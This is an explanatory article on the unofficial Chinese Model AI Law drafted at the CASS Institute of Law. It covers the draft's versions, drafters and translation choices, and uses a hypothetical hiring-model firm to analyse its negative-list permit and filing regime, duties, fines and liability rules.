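# The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences Institute of Law and its Model AI Law

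## Who wrote the Model AI Law, and why

The Model AI Law (人工智能示范法, abbreviated MAIL) is an unofficial draft statute for regulating artificial intelligence in China. Zhou Hui of the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy in Beijing, led the scholars who wrote it. They published the first version in August 2023 and have revised it at least three times since. Its main provision is a published "negative list" of AI products and services that companies could develop or offer only with a government permit.

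The draft has no legal force, and the drafters offered it only as reference material for legislators. Version 1.0 is nevertheless laid out like a finished law, with 73 articles and a blank for the date it would take effect. As of 2026, China's legislature had not published its own draft of a general AI law, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for business lawyers.

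### The Institute of Law and Zhou Hui

The Institute of Law is a research institute within CASS, which reports to the State Council, China's cabinet. The Institute edits the *Chinese Journal of Law* (法学研究), and its scholars compile an annual *Rule of Law Blue Book*. Law schools and ministry-run institutes work on the same questions. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, for instance, belongs to the industry ministry, which already regulates part of the field. The Institute of Law does not answer to a regulator, which perhaps made it easier for Zhou's team to propose a new national AI regulator with powers over areas that existing agencies now oversee.

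Zhou works in the Institute's Cyber and Information Law Research Office. He was its deputy director when version 1.0 came out, according to *Forum* (Webster and Zhou, 2023), a set of expert comments published on DigiChina, Stanford University's site on Chinese technology policy. He still held the post in December 2024, when he gave a talk at Nanchang University, according to the university's *中国社会科学院法学院周辉副教授莅临南昌大学法学院开展“人工智能立法：全球治理与中国方案”主题讲座* (2025). He also teaches law at CASS's own university.

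Zhou's work on AI governance predates ChatGPT. In 2021 CASS's publishing house brought out *人工智能治理：场景、原则与规则* ("AI governance: scenarios, principles and rules"), which he wrote with Xu Jiujiu, Zhu Yue and others. Xu and Zhu also co-wrote version 3.0 of the Model AI Law.

The draft grew out of a CASS research project on how China reviews the ethics of AI and regulates it, and version 1.0 carries the project group's name. In his Nanchang talk, Zhou criticized ethics review because leading companies had too little practical guidance and reviewers worked from abstract principles, case by case, which made it hard to judge a specific use. He also doubted that the experts were representative and neutral enough. He concluded that China should govern AI through rules. The talk came sixteen months after version 1.0, so it is partly a justification after the fact. But it fits the draft, which turns broad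 principles into duties that a regulator can check.

Other scholars at the Institute favor different approaches to AI legislation. Zhi Zhenfeng, chief editor of a blue book on internet law, told Legal Daily (*我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议*, 2026) that China's path is to make rules for particular fields first and pass a unified AI law once conditions are right. His colleague Wang Yi does want a dedicated law, but argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) for building it around public trust, to avoid endlessly weighing efficiency, safety and innovation against one another. The Model AI Law is therefore best read as the work of Zhou's team and its partners, not as the position of the Institute or CASS.

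### How a Chinese law is made

In *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues sort Chinese legal rules into four tiers. Laws rank highest and are passed by the National People's Congress (NPC, the national legislature) or its Standing Committee. The State Council's administrative regulations come next, followed by the rules of ministries and local authorities, and then a large body of guidance documents.

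One or more ministries usually draft a law on a technical subject. The Ministry of Justice reviews the draft, and the State Council approves it and sends it to the NPC Standing Committee. The Standing Committee normally debates a bill at three separate sessions, called readings, before it votes, and it invites public comment during this process. The State Council and the Standing Committee publish yearly plans of the bills they expect to handle, but the plans are not binding and bills are often delayed.

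The State Council's plan for 2023, which its General Office issued at the end of May and published on 6 June, included an AI law. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor in Chongqing, quotes the plan's cautious wording in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024), a collection of short essays by Chinese specialists: the government would "prepare to submit" a draft AI law to the Standing Committee. This set no deadline, but it showed legal scholars that officials would eventually need a text, while the main choices were still open.

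Version 1.0 appeared ten weeks later. According to Webster and Zhou, the drafters described it in their explanatory note as a reference for legislative work and already announced a version 2.0. A team led by Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law published the rival Scholars' Draft in March 2024. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reported that Zhejiang University added another draft in October 2026.

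Specialists draw different lessons about the influence of such drafts from the usual precedent, China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Wang and colleagues cite it as proof that experts have substantially shaped Chinese legislation. Webster and Zhou, however, recount that a government office asked a team that included another CASS scholar, Zhou Hanhua, to work on personal information protection, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years. By the time officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that little of the 2005 text is visible in the final law.

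Both accounts appear to rest on the same interview with Zhou Hanhua, and they are compatible, because experts can influence a law over many years even if their original draft disappears. The second account is more useful for predicting China's AI law from the Model AI Law, since that earlier team was working at the government's request and its articles still did not survive.

### The rules already in force

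The drafters were not starting from nothing. When version 1.0 came out, China had three sets of binding rules aimed at particular uses of AI, all from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator:

- Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover services that select or rank content for users, such as video feeds.
- Rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover synthetic images, audio, video and text, including deepfakes, and require labels on content that could mislead people.
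- The Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, cover generative AI services that companies offer to the public in China.

The three share a register. Providers of certain services must file details of their algorithms with the regulator, which publishes much of the information. Wang and colleagues cite a count of 2,579 entries by August 2024, of which 1,919 concerned deep synthesis and 188 concerned generative AI.

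Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the regulator's first draft of the Interim Measures, from April 2023, as extremely focused on control, with obligations that ran from development to the finished service. The final text of July 2023 made much more room for innovation. Seven bodies signed it, including the ministries for science, industry, education and public security.

In his essay for Yang and colleagues, Zhou Hui argues for a law on the grounds that these rules rank too low in the legal order, which limits what they can cover and which tools they can use. Under China's general statutes on penalties and licensing, a ministry acting on its own authority can add warnings, public criticism and limited fines, but it cannot create a new permit requirement. A negative list with permits would therefore need a law, or at least a State Council regulation. Zhou also wants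 to end the overlap between agencies, which Chinese lawyers call "nine dragons governing the water". Seven agencies signed the interim rules, which suggests that the overlap he describes is real.

He gives development and risk equal weight, and says a good law should remove obstacles for AI companies and make regulation more predictable. Wang Jun, another drafter, made a commercial version of this argument when version 1.0 came out. According to Johanna Costigan's comment for Webster and Zhou, Wang thought that consumers' distrust was holding the AI industry back and that clear obligations would improve the business environment. Neither drafter offered figures to support this, and companies facing a new permit might well disagree.

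### Versions and dates

Zhou expects the text to keep changing. Where a question is not ripe for an answer, he writes, the law should point in a direction and leave room for later additions. The team numbers its drafts like software:

- Version 1.0 came out on 15 August 2023, the day the Interim Measures took effect. Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0(Expert Draft)* gives 16 August, but Wang and colleagues, who have close ties to the project, give the 15th.
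- Version 1.1 followed on 7 September 2023. The law firm Akin, in Akin's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), told clients to expect further revisions.
- Version 2.0 came out on 16 April 2024 at a conference that CASS hosted with the Internet Society of China and several universities, Tsinghua among them.
- Version 3.0 came out on 29 March 2025 at an AI forum of the China Law Society's association for network and information law.

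The Chinese text of version 3.0 came out in March 2025, about three months before the multilingual edition. English-language readers may mistake the multilingual edition's date on Zenodo, an open research archive, for the release date; that edition is dated 28 June 2025. The *Legal Daily* reporter Yang names the forum and the day of the March release in *智能向善的新解法*. The March date is also consistent with MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025), a trade report of 3 April on an "updated academic proposal". As of December 2026, version 3.0 is the latest known version.

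News coverage can also mislead about the draft's status. The state-run Global Times headlined its report on version 2.0 *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (Global Times, 2024), though the article makes clear that academic institutes had issued the text.

### Drafters and translators

Version 1.0 lists only the CASS project group. By version 2.0, the drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and they included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). The advisers may give the draft a channel to officials, but their involvement doesn't show that any ministry supports it.

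*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, the archive entry by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists thirty "creators", with Zhou Hui first. The list includes Wang and all four colleagues who co-wrote the article on the draft. They are a mixed group, affiliated with three universities, a government information centre, and a technology company where one of them is data protection officer. Their article is a valuable guide to the draft, but they took part in the project, so their comparisons with rival proposals may not be impartial.

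Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, arranged the English translation of version 1.0. Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou edited it, with contributions from Ben Murphy, Rogier Creemers and Hunter Dorwart. DigiChina published it as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (DigiChina, 2023) and warned that it had not checked the translation for accuracy.

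With version 2.0, the drafters themselves began to address foreign readers. Global Times reported plans for English, French and Spanish translations, partly so that China could learn from other countries' experience. The archive entries for *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) and version 3.0 both give the title in French and Spanish as well as Chinese, but neither names the translators. The list of thirty "creators" for version 3.0 does not separate drafters from translators, so some of them may have only translated the text.

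### Safety or security: the word 安全

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) causes the most trouble in translation because it means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually distinguish the two. AI safety concerns harm from the system itself, such as a model that escapes human control, while security concerns attacks, data leaks or threats to the state.

The translators of version 1.0 chose between "security" and "safety" case by case and explained their method in a note. They wrote "security" where the focus seemed to be cybersecurity, data security or social stability, and "safety" where the subject was closer to AI safety as scientists abroad understand it. Where both meanings seemed present, they wrote "safety/security".

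Article 1, for example, uses 安全 twice in one sentence. (Article numbers change between versions, and those given without a version refer to version 1.0.) The English translation uses "security" in one place and "safe" in the other, so the law would safeguard China's "sovereignty, development, and security" and promote the "safe development of AI". Both choices are sensible, but English readers can't see that the same word and idea run through the Chinese sentence.

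The translation has more practical consequences in the articles on assessments, where it renders one Chinese term, 安全评估, in three ways. Article 26 requires a company applying for a permit to submit an "AI security assessment", Article 39 requires developers and providers to carry out "safety/security evaluations", and Article 50 requires "safety/security assessments" from providers on the negative list. A compliance team working only from the English could easily plan for a cybersecurity test in its permit application and a broader review later, a distinction the Chinese wording doesn't make.

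## Deciding whether an AI system needs a permit, a filing or neither

A company working through the Model AI Law would first check that the law covers its activity and then look for its product on the negative list. If the product is listed, the company needs a permit before starting work on it. For other products, version 1.0 requires the provider to file information with the regulator shortly after launch, and version 2.0 exempts smaller services from filing.

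A hypothetical Chinese firm with annual revenue of 2 billion yuan wants to build a model that ranks job applicants and sell it to employers.

### Scope and roles

Article 71 defines AI as automated systems that operate with some autonomy, serve particular goals and can influence a physical or virtual environment, for instance by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition covers data, models, service interfaces and devices that contain AI. It resembles the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The EU adopted the OECD definition with slight changes, and Chinese scholars now widely accept it, according to Wang and colleagues. The hiring model clearly meets Article 71's definition.

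The same article sorts people and organisations into developers, providers and users. A developer only researches and develops AI, for example by designing algorithms, labelling data or training models. A provider offers AI commercially or to the public, whether or not it charges, and anyone who gives such a service technical support is also a provider. The firm is a provider because it sells its model, and the employers who buy it are users. The job applicants fit none of these categories, although the rankings affect them most.

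A firm's role can determine what paperwork it needs. If the firm kept the model for its own recruitment, it would probably count as a developer and a user but not as a provider. Only providers have to file under Article 44, so an unlisted in-house tool would need no filing. A listed tool would still need a permit, because the permit requirement also applies to developers.

Version 1.0 has no exemption for research. Han Xuzhi, a law professor in Shanghai, argues in his essay for Yang and colleagues that an AI law should exempt pure science, because university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties. He would also exempt free open-source releases, personal and household use, and military AI, none of which Article 2 exempts.

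The model law would apply to activity outside China that affects, or may affect, China's national security, its public interests or the rights of its people and organisations. Han supports such a rule and points out that the EU's AI Act also applies abroad when people use a system's output in the EU. The EU test is easier for a company to apply, because a foreign developer can usually find out where customers use its output but can hardly rule out every possible effect on a Chinese interest.

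### What would go on the list

The National AI Office, the new regulator that version 1.0 proposes, would lead the drafting of the negative list and update it periodically. Under Article 23, it would consider how important the AI is to economic and social development, and how much damage would follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, illegally obtained or illegally used it. The damage may be to national security, the public interest, the economic order, or the rights of individuals and organisations.

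These criteria suit an AI system that runs a power grid better than one that ranks job applicants. A biased hiring model can do harm while working as designed, with no attacker involved. The Office might still list it, perhaps by treating unlawful discrimination as "illegal use", but the draft includes no list, so it is unclear whether the hiring model would be on it.

Legal scholars at Nanjing University chose differently in their draft law of April 2026. It names employment as a high-risk field, alongside education, finance and health care, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Under that draft, the firm would know from the statute that its product was high-risk.

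A company can apply for a permit to offer services on the "negative list", so the list is not a ban, although its name can suggest one. Johanna Costigan's description of the listed services as "off-limits" in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, the 2023 forum by Webster, Zhou and others, is therefore too strong. In the same forum, Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, notes that the draft has no list of prohibited applications.

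The Office must publish the first list at least six months before the law takes effect (Article 73), so the government would have to set up the Office before the law that names it is in force. The Office need only publish later revisions promptly, and no article gives companies a transition period for them. On a plain reading, a firm would be operating without a permit from the day the Office adds its product to the list.

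### Getting and keeping a permit

Article 24 requires a permit before a company develops or offers a listed product. To qualify under Article 25, the applicant needs:

- legal personality in China, with a Chinese citizen as the main person in charge;
- dedicated staff who know quality control, safety, human oversight and compliance;
- sound systems for quality management, network data security and ethics review;
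- technical measures that keep the AI safe and controllable, and an emergency plan that fits the risks;
- suitable premises, facilities and funding.

The application must contain evidence on these points. It also needs an AI security assessment, a catalogue of technical documents and a summary of logs from the technical safeguards (Article 26). These requirements are awkward for a developer that has not yet started work, because it has no system to assess and little to log. The drafters may have been thinking mainly of companies with a finished model to launch.

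The Office makes an initial review within 10 working days and can ask for missing documents. If the applicant has no good reason for failing to supply them, the application lapses. Once the documents are complete, the Office must decide within 45 days of accepting the application, and its head can approve a 10-day extension. If the Office refuses a permit, it must do so in writing and give reasons. Article 27 sets no consequence for a late decision, so an applicant could not treat silence as approval.

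The English and Chinese texts differ slightly on when the 45-day period starts. In DigiChina's translation, the initial review follows the "receiving" of an application and the 45 days run from "accepting" it. The Chinese uses the same verb, 受理 (to accept), in both places, which suggests that the initial review falls within the 45 days. A cautious applicant would allow time for the two periods to run one after the other.

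A permit states its duration and scope, though the draft sets no standard duration. The holder must display the permit number on the product (Article 30) and may apply for renewal six months before the permit expires. Article 29 also requires a new application whenever technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risks. This could become the most burdensome part of the permit system, because AI companies update their models constantly and the article covers any change in risk, apparently even a reduction. If the firm retrained its hiring model to remove a bias, it might have to apply again.

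The Office can suspend a permit if the holder's violation of the law is followed by a major safety incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties. It can revoke the permit if the holder misses the deadline for corrections or has another incident or penalty after the suspension (Article 28). Permit holders also have extra safety duties, and operating without a permit can lead to a fine based on revenue.

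### Filing, and who can skip it

Providers of unlisted products file within 10 working days of launch. Under Article 44 they submit their contact details, the product's name and field of use, the types of algorithm in it, a safety self-assessment and the text they propose to make public. If any of this changes, they have 10 working days to update it. The authority issues a filing number within 30 working days if the papers are complete. Otherwise, it has 10 working days to ask for what is missing (Article 45). The provider then displays the number on its website or app.

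If the firm sells its hiring model to employers, the timetable under version 1.0 would look like this:

| | Model on the list (assumed) | Model not on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First contact with the regulator | Before development or sale | Within 10 working days of launch |
| First check of the papers | Within 10 working days | Within 10 working days, if papers are missing |
| Result | Decision within 45 days of acceptance, or 55 with an extension | Filing number within 30 working days of submitting complete papers |
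| Can the firm sell in the meantime? | No | Yes |

A permit takes up to 55 days from acceptance, and a filing number can take up to 40 working days after launch, or 56 days if there are no public holidays. The waits are almost equally long, but the firm earns money from the unlisted model while it waits. The listed model might also need two permits, one before development and one before sale, unless the Office granted a single permit for both. The firm's revenue of 2 billion yuan would matter only for a fine.

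Version 2.0 narrowed the filing duty. In his essay for Yang and colleagues, Zhou Hui describes three outcomes:

- Listed products still need a permit, for development as well as for sale.
- Providers of unlisted products file only if their service reaches a certain number of users.
- Unlisted services below that number, and companies that only do research and development, file nothing.

Zhou gives no figure for the threshold. The exemption for research may be only a small change, since Article 44 of version 1.0 already placed the duty on providers alone. The relief for small services is new. Zhou's reason is that filings and permits cost money, and the state should focus on the main risks. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a note to clients, likewise presents the split between permits and filings as a way to avoid excessive compliance burdens.

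Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology gives some support for the threshold in the same collection. She reports that small Chinese AI companies generally know little about the current rules, and she warns that treating every company alike can favor the large ones. But the number of users is a poor measure of harm for a product like the hiring model. Its users are employers, and fifty of them could run hundreds of thousands of applicants through the model while the service might still fall below the threshold.

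Version 3.0 keeps the basic arrangement. The drafters' archive entry, by Zhou and colleagues, describes a licensing and registry regime based on a negative list, and AI Safety in China (2025), an earlier issue of Concordia's newsletter, confirms that high-risk uses still require permits. Neither mentions the user threshold. The threshold probably remains, since the newsletter found that the new version did not significantly refine the earlier proposals on safety and governance. A company would still need to check the current text of the law before relying on the exemption.

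### Foreign companies

A foreign developer or provider that falls under Article 2 must set up a dedicated agency or appoint a representative in China, and give the Office its contact details (Article 41). That and the filing would be enough for an unlisted product, but a listed product would need a permit, which only a legal person established in China and run by a Chinese citizen can hold.

Article 25 does not restrict ownership, so a foreign group could probably apply through a Chinese subsidiary with a Chinese head. The draft doesn't define the "main person in charge", so it is unclear whether a group whose local chief executive is a foreigner could satisfy the rule through another senior post. Together, Articles 2 and 24 could also require a permit for work done entirely abroad. On this reading, a laboratory in London would need a Chinese company before it could train a listed model with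 possible effects in China. China could hardly enforce that against a business with no presence in the country.

If a foreign organisation's AI activities infringe the rights of Chinese citizens or harm national security or the public interest, Article 59 lets the Office restrict or prohibit its AI activities in China. The article calls this placing the organisation on a "negative list". The Model AI Law also uses that term for the list of products that need a permit.

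Article 60 would allow China to respond in kind if another country discriminates against it in AI research, investment or trade. Cheng lists continuing American pressure as one of the long-term problems facing China's AI industry, and this article would give China a legal basis for responding to it.

Article 11 commits China to international cooperation and to promoting mutual recognition of AI rules and standards. This could eventually spare foreign companies some duplicate testing. But mutual recognition is only an aim for now, because the permit procedure doesn't require the Office to accept foreign certificates.

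### The National AI Office

Article 12 makes the Office responsible for both developing and managing AI, so the same body would promote the industry and police it. Provinces and major cities would have their own AI authorities. The Office would write rules, organise standards and audits, run a risk-warning system, handle complaints and investigate violations (Article 51). If it found a serious risk, it could summon a company and demand corrections, an explanation or an outside audit. If it expected harm, it could order the company to suspend the activity (Article 54).

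AI work that may affect national security would also have to pass a security review, and the result would be final (Article 52). The article refers to existing national rules for the procedure and does not name the agency in charge.

The Office would also run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under supervision with lighter duties. Article 56 leaves later rules to settle who can take part, how the tests work, and how far participants' duties and liability are reduced. It does not settle whether a company in the sandbox could work on a listed product without a permit. Zhou's account of version 2.0 also describes a larger experiment, "AI special zones", whose host cities would have more freedom to govern AI in their own way.

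Version 2.0 also tells the regulator to form an expert committee on AI ethics. According to Zhou, the committee would study ethical problems and guide ethics reviews. It would not decide on permits. This role fits his criticism of how ethics review works in China. Version 3.0 goes further and requires public bodies that develop, provide or use AI to set up their own ethics reviews, according to AI Safety in China.

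### Mingli Shi's two objections

Mingli Shi, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, doubted in 2023 that the negative list would protect innovation as the drafters intended. She argued that a long, broad or vague list could still hold back the technology, and that the draft had too little detail to prevent this.

The drafters see the list as the solution to unclear risk categories. According to Zhou, they worried that such categories would disrupt companies' plans and raise their costs, especially while AI is changing so fast. With a published list, a company doesn't have to classify its own product without knowing whether the regulator will agree.

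That is an advantage, but only once a good list exists. Until then, the uncertainty has just moved from the company's lawyers to the Office. Version 1.0 doesn't limit the list's length or require public consultation. Version 3.0 adds a partial safeguard by requiring the government to assess existing rules and change or abolish those that hinder innovation or compromise safety. Naming the risky fields in the law, as the Nanjing scholars do, would make the system more predictable but not necessarily keep the list short. Their high-risk category is so broad that requiring permits for all of it would lead to what Shi feared. The rival Scholars' Draft avoids the problem by replacing permits with a notification system.

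Shi's other objection concerns the Office. The Personal Information Protection Law already makes one agency, the Cyberspace Administration, responsible for coordinating the protection of personal data. Yet supervision remains split among that agency, the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and others. Shi concluded that a new AI office would need concrete powers of its own, and that the law would have to limit existing agencies' powers.

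Version 1.0 does only the first of these. It gives the Office power to make rules, investigate and punish, but it leaves other departments' responsibilities intact, since Article 12 just requires them to cooperate "based on their respective responsibilities". The filing rules are also unclear about who is in charge. The national authority issues permits, but under Article 44 filings go to "the government body with authority over the matter", which could be the Office or a local AI authority.

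Zhou wants a single regulator to end the overlap between agencies, but the draft doesn't say what any of them would give up. Qiheng Chen, also writing in the forum, thinks that deciding which systems need a permit or a filing first requires answering the harder question of which AI harms existing laws and regulators can't address.

Existing agencies have continued to make rules jointly. In April 2026, according to AI Safety in China, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued final measures on AI ethics review. The measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, and add a round of expert review for certain high-risk projects. The National AI Office would become an eleventh institution alongside these ten unless a law took away some of their powers.

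## Duties, penalties and relief for developers and providers

The firm with the hiring model has duties under the Model AI Law from before launch until after it withdraws the product. Version 1.0 sets out broad principles in its first chapter and specific duties in its fourth, and most of the fines are for breaching the specific duties.

### General principles

Article 4 requires everyone who develops, provides or uses AI to ensure that humans can continuously supervise and control it, with human welfare as the ultimate goal. Articles 5 to 8 add safety, transparency, responsibility for one's own activities, and fairness, which includes considering the needs of minors, older people and people with disabilities. Article 14, which is closer to China's existing internet rules, requires respect for "socialist core values" and forbids content that incites subversion or ethnic hatred, among other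 things. It also protects intellectual property, privacy, consumers and workers.

None of these principles carries a fine of its own, because Article 61, the main penalty provision, covers only later articles. This matters most for human control, which only Article 50 turns into a precise duty, and that article binds only providers of AI on the negative list. If the Office left the hiring model off the list, the firm would have to respect human control in general, but no article would specify what it had to build.

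### Duties by role

Version 1.0 divides the work between the company that builds a system and the company that offers it:

| | Developer | Provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before launch | Test for security risks; prevent bias in training data, labelling and model design | Test for security risks; assess the risks of the intended use |
| During use | Help providers explain the system and manage its risks | Manage input and output data to prevent bias; keep automatic logs; train staff |
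| After a security incident | Fix the problem and notify providers | Respond, inform users and report to the regulator |
| Records and audits | Share risk records with providers, while protecting trade secrets | Keep risk records for at least three years; audit at least every two years |

Developers and providers must also carry out safety evaluations and ethics reviews. Articles 39 and 40 leave the content of these evaluations and reviews to other national rules. Wang and colleagues report that version 2.0 adds specific duties for state bodies and platform operators.

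A firm that trains its own model counts only as a provider if it also sells the model, so on a literal reading it would have no duty to prevent bias in its training data. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, since many AI companies both train and sell models, and a regulator would probably apply the duties of both developers and providers.

Article 34 sets out whom developers and providers must notify of a security incident. Suppose the firm had built its tool on another company's model, and the tool began exposing applicants' files. The firm would have to act at once, tell the employers who use the tool, and report to the regulator what had happened, the extent of the damage and what it had done in response. It would not have to tell the employers if its fix effectively prevented actual harm, although the Office could overrule that choice. The firm would also have to notify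 the model's developer. If the developer found that the flaw arose during development, it would have to warn its other providers and suspend the product until it had solved the problem. The article sets no deadline in hours or days for any of these steps.

In the forum by Webster and Zhou, Qiheng Chen considers this division of work an advance on the Interim Measures, which treat upstream and downstream companies alike as service providers. Chen expects that requiring developers to help with explanations and risk evaluations will stop them from avoiding responsibility through contract terms or by claiming business secrets.

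The rules on records and audits are less strict. Article 38 has a separate paragraph on developers, but that paragraph again requires providers to keep the records, perhaps by mistake. Article 46 lets providers audit themselves or choose an outside auditor. The regulator can require an outside audit only after finding a serious risk or an incident.

If the Office listed the hiring model, the firm would also need technical documentation, a quality management system covering the product's whole life, and a way for people to intervene or take over at any time (Article 50). Article 42 gives developers of listed AI similar duties during development, except for the takeover duty. Both articles require documentation that meets "the requirements of this law", but the draft never specifies what the documentation must contain. It is also less clear what a takeover would involve for a ranking model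 than for a self-driving car. The firm could argue that it complies because recruiters can override any ranking, even if they rarely do.

### Foundation models

Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models, who must manage risks to national security, the public interest, individual rights and the economic order, and maintain sound systems for managing the model and its data. They must also set fair rules for companies that build on their models, and stop serving those that seriously violate the law. Each developer must set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise its work on the model, and must publish a social responsibility report every year.

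Jason Zhou, the Concordia AI researcher who co-edited the translation, reads these duties as a response to frontier risks, the risks posed by increasingly capable general-purpose models. In his comment for Webster and Zhou, he groups Article 43 with the requirements for human oversight and control in Articles 25 and 50. Several influential Chinese experts had already expressed concern about such risks, and he sees the draft as further evidence that Chinese and international expert views were converging somewhat. He adds that the draft is vague about which capabilities count as high-risk, and that it was not yet clear how the safeguards would be implemented.

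The text supports his reading only in part. Article 43 doesn't mention loss of control or any particular dangerous capability, or require testing for one. Its list of risks largely repeats the general criteria for the negative list. Since version 1.0 does not define "foundation model", a university's small language model could need the same outside supervisors as the most capable commercial system. The takeover duty in Article 50 applies when a company provides a listed system, but a highly capable model could cause harm earlier, during training or internal testing.

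The oversight body is also weak. Article 43 gives it no power to delay a release or to see particular documents, and leaves open who appoints and pays its members. Zhou Hui seems aware of the difficulty. In his 2024 paper *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* ("Platform governance of safety risks from AI foundation models"), he argues that the companies behind these models are well placed to find and reduce risks because they can adjust the models themselves. But he finds that their governance bodies lack authority and representativeness, that they have too little computing power for testing, and that the companies favor their own interests. A mainly external body could help with the last problem, but it would still lack authority unless later rules supplied it.

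### What users can demand

Under Article 35, a provider must tell people that they are dealing with AI before the interaction starts, unless this is obvious from the situation. It must also give the product's purpose and basic workings, its permit or filing information, and the user's rights and ways to seek a remedy. Article 36 gives users a right to an explanation of how a product reaches decisions when it greatly affects individuals' rights and interests, and they can complain if the provider's explanation is unreasonable.

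In the hiring example, the right to an explanation goes to the wrong person, because the employer, as the user, can ask the firm how the model ranks people, but the applicant it ranked last cannot, at least under Article 36. Version 3.0 probably doesn't change this, because it still defines a user as someone who uses AI according to its functions and purposes. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong quote that definition in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* (2025), an article on the duties of generative AI users. They argue that those who use generative AI in commercial services or to process personal information should themselves have to make disclosures and give explanations. A similar rule for hiring tools would let the applicant ask the employer for an explanation, and the employer could then ask the firm.

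According to the summary by Zhou and colleagues, version 3.0 adds clauses on end-user rights and whistleblower protection, but the summary doesn't list the rights or describe the protection. The whistleblower rule addresses a weakness in version 1.0. Article 31 of that version lets anyone report unlawful work on listed products, but no article protects an employee from being dismissed for doing so. Employees are often the only people who could know that a company had skipped a safety test or begun training a listed model without a permit.

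### Fines

The largest fines depend on the previous year's revenue, which for the firm is 2 billion yuan:

| Violation | Highest fine for the firm |
| --- | --- |
| Breach of a duty that the firm refuses to correct (Article 61) | 1 million yuan |
| Serious breach of a duty (Article 61) | 50 million or 80 million yuan |
| Work on a listed product without a permit (Article 63) | 80 million yuan |
| Serious case of concealment or false papers in a filing (Article 64) | 100,000 yuan |

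For an ordinary breach, the Office would first order corrections, issue a warning and confiscate illegal gains, and it could stop the service. Managers and other staff directly responsible could be fined between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan each, or up to 1 million in serious cases. The firm could also lose its business license for a serious breach.

Article 61 sets the maximum fine for a serious breach at 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue, but doesn't state which limit applies. For a firm with revenue of 2 billion yuan, 4% is 80 million, which is 30 million more than the fixed sum. The ambiguity matters even more to small companies, since the fixed sum is the higher limit for any company with revenue below 1.25 billion yuan. A company with revenue of 100 million yuan would face a maximum of either 4 million or 50 million, which is half its annual revenue. Article 62 requires the regulator to keep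 fines proportionate and to consider intent, damage, remedies and past conduct. This would probably prevent the most excessive fines, but it wouldn't settle which maximum applies.

The fine for working without a permit depends entirely on the previous year's revenue, so a new laboratory that had earned nothing would face a maximum fine of zero for training a listed model. The Office could still order it to stop, and prosecutors could act if the conduct was also a crime.

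The penalties for breaking the filing rules are uneven too. A provider that never files could pay 1 million yuan or more under Article 61, while one that files false papers risks at most 100,000 yuan under Article 64, unless the regulator also treats the false papers as a breach of the filing duty.

DigiChina's translation of version 1.0 also has two wrong cross-references. Article 63 punishes unlicensed work as a violation of Article 32, but Article 32 only lets people ask the regulator questions about listed AI. The ban on unlicensed work is in Article 24. Article 61 covers violations of Articles 34 to 51, but the duties of developers and providers are in Articles 33 to 50. Article 61 therefore omits the duty in Article 33 to test a system before launch and includes Article 51, which lists the regulator's own tasks. Because the range is off by one at both ends, the drafters probably removed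 an article late and did not update the reference.

A legislature would easily catch these cross-reference errors, but if someone copied the text unchanged, a company could argue that the law set no fine for skipping the tests. The drafters' published summaries of versions 2.0 and 3.0 mention neither cross-reference, but they are short overviews, so the omission doesn't show that the errors remain. Anyone relying on a later version would need to check its penalty articles.

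### Compensation

Civil liability depends on fault, but Article 66 shifts part of the burden of proof. If an AI system infringes someone's rights and causes damage, a developer or provider that has failed in its duties under the law must pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault. This applies to every duty under the law, including the testing duty that Article 61 omits.

An applicant who believed that the hiring model had marked her down because of her age could sue, since Article 66 protects "affected individuals" as well as users. She would first have to show that she suffered damage and that the firm had breached a duty, for instance by failing to prevent harmful bias. This would be difficult because she would need to know how the model ranked her, and the employer, rather than the applicant, has the right to ask. If she succeeded, the firm would have to prove that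 it was not at fault, and its best evidence would be its risk records and audits.

A court would base compensation on the applicant's loss or the firm's gain. If neither were clear, it would set the amount according to the actual circumstances. If a provider broke the law and harmed many people, prosecutors, consumer organisations and bodies chosen by the Office could also sue in the public interest (Article 67). Such suits may work better against biased hiring, because a pattern across thousands of applicants is easier to prove than the reason for one rejection.

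### Leniency for compliant companies

Article 69 could cancel much of this liability to the state. If a company has violated the law but an evaluation finds its compliance program effective, the regulator should record the violation as minor and impose no punishment. In criminal cases, the company would join China's pilot program for corporate compliance reform. Prosecutors could then decline to approve an arrest, drop the case or recommend a lighter sentence.

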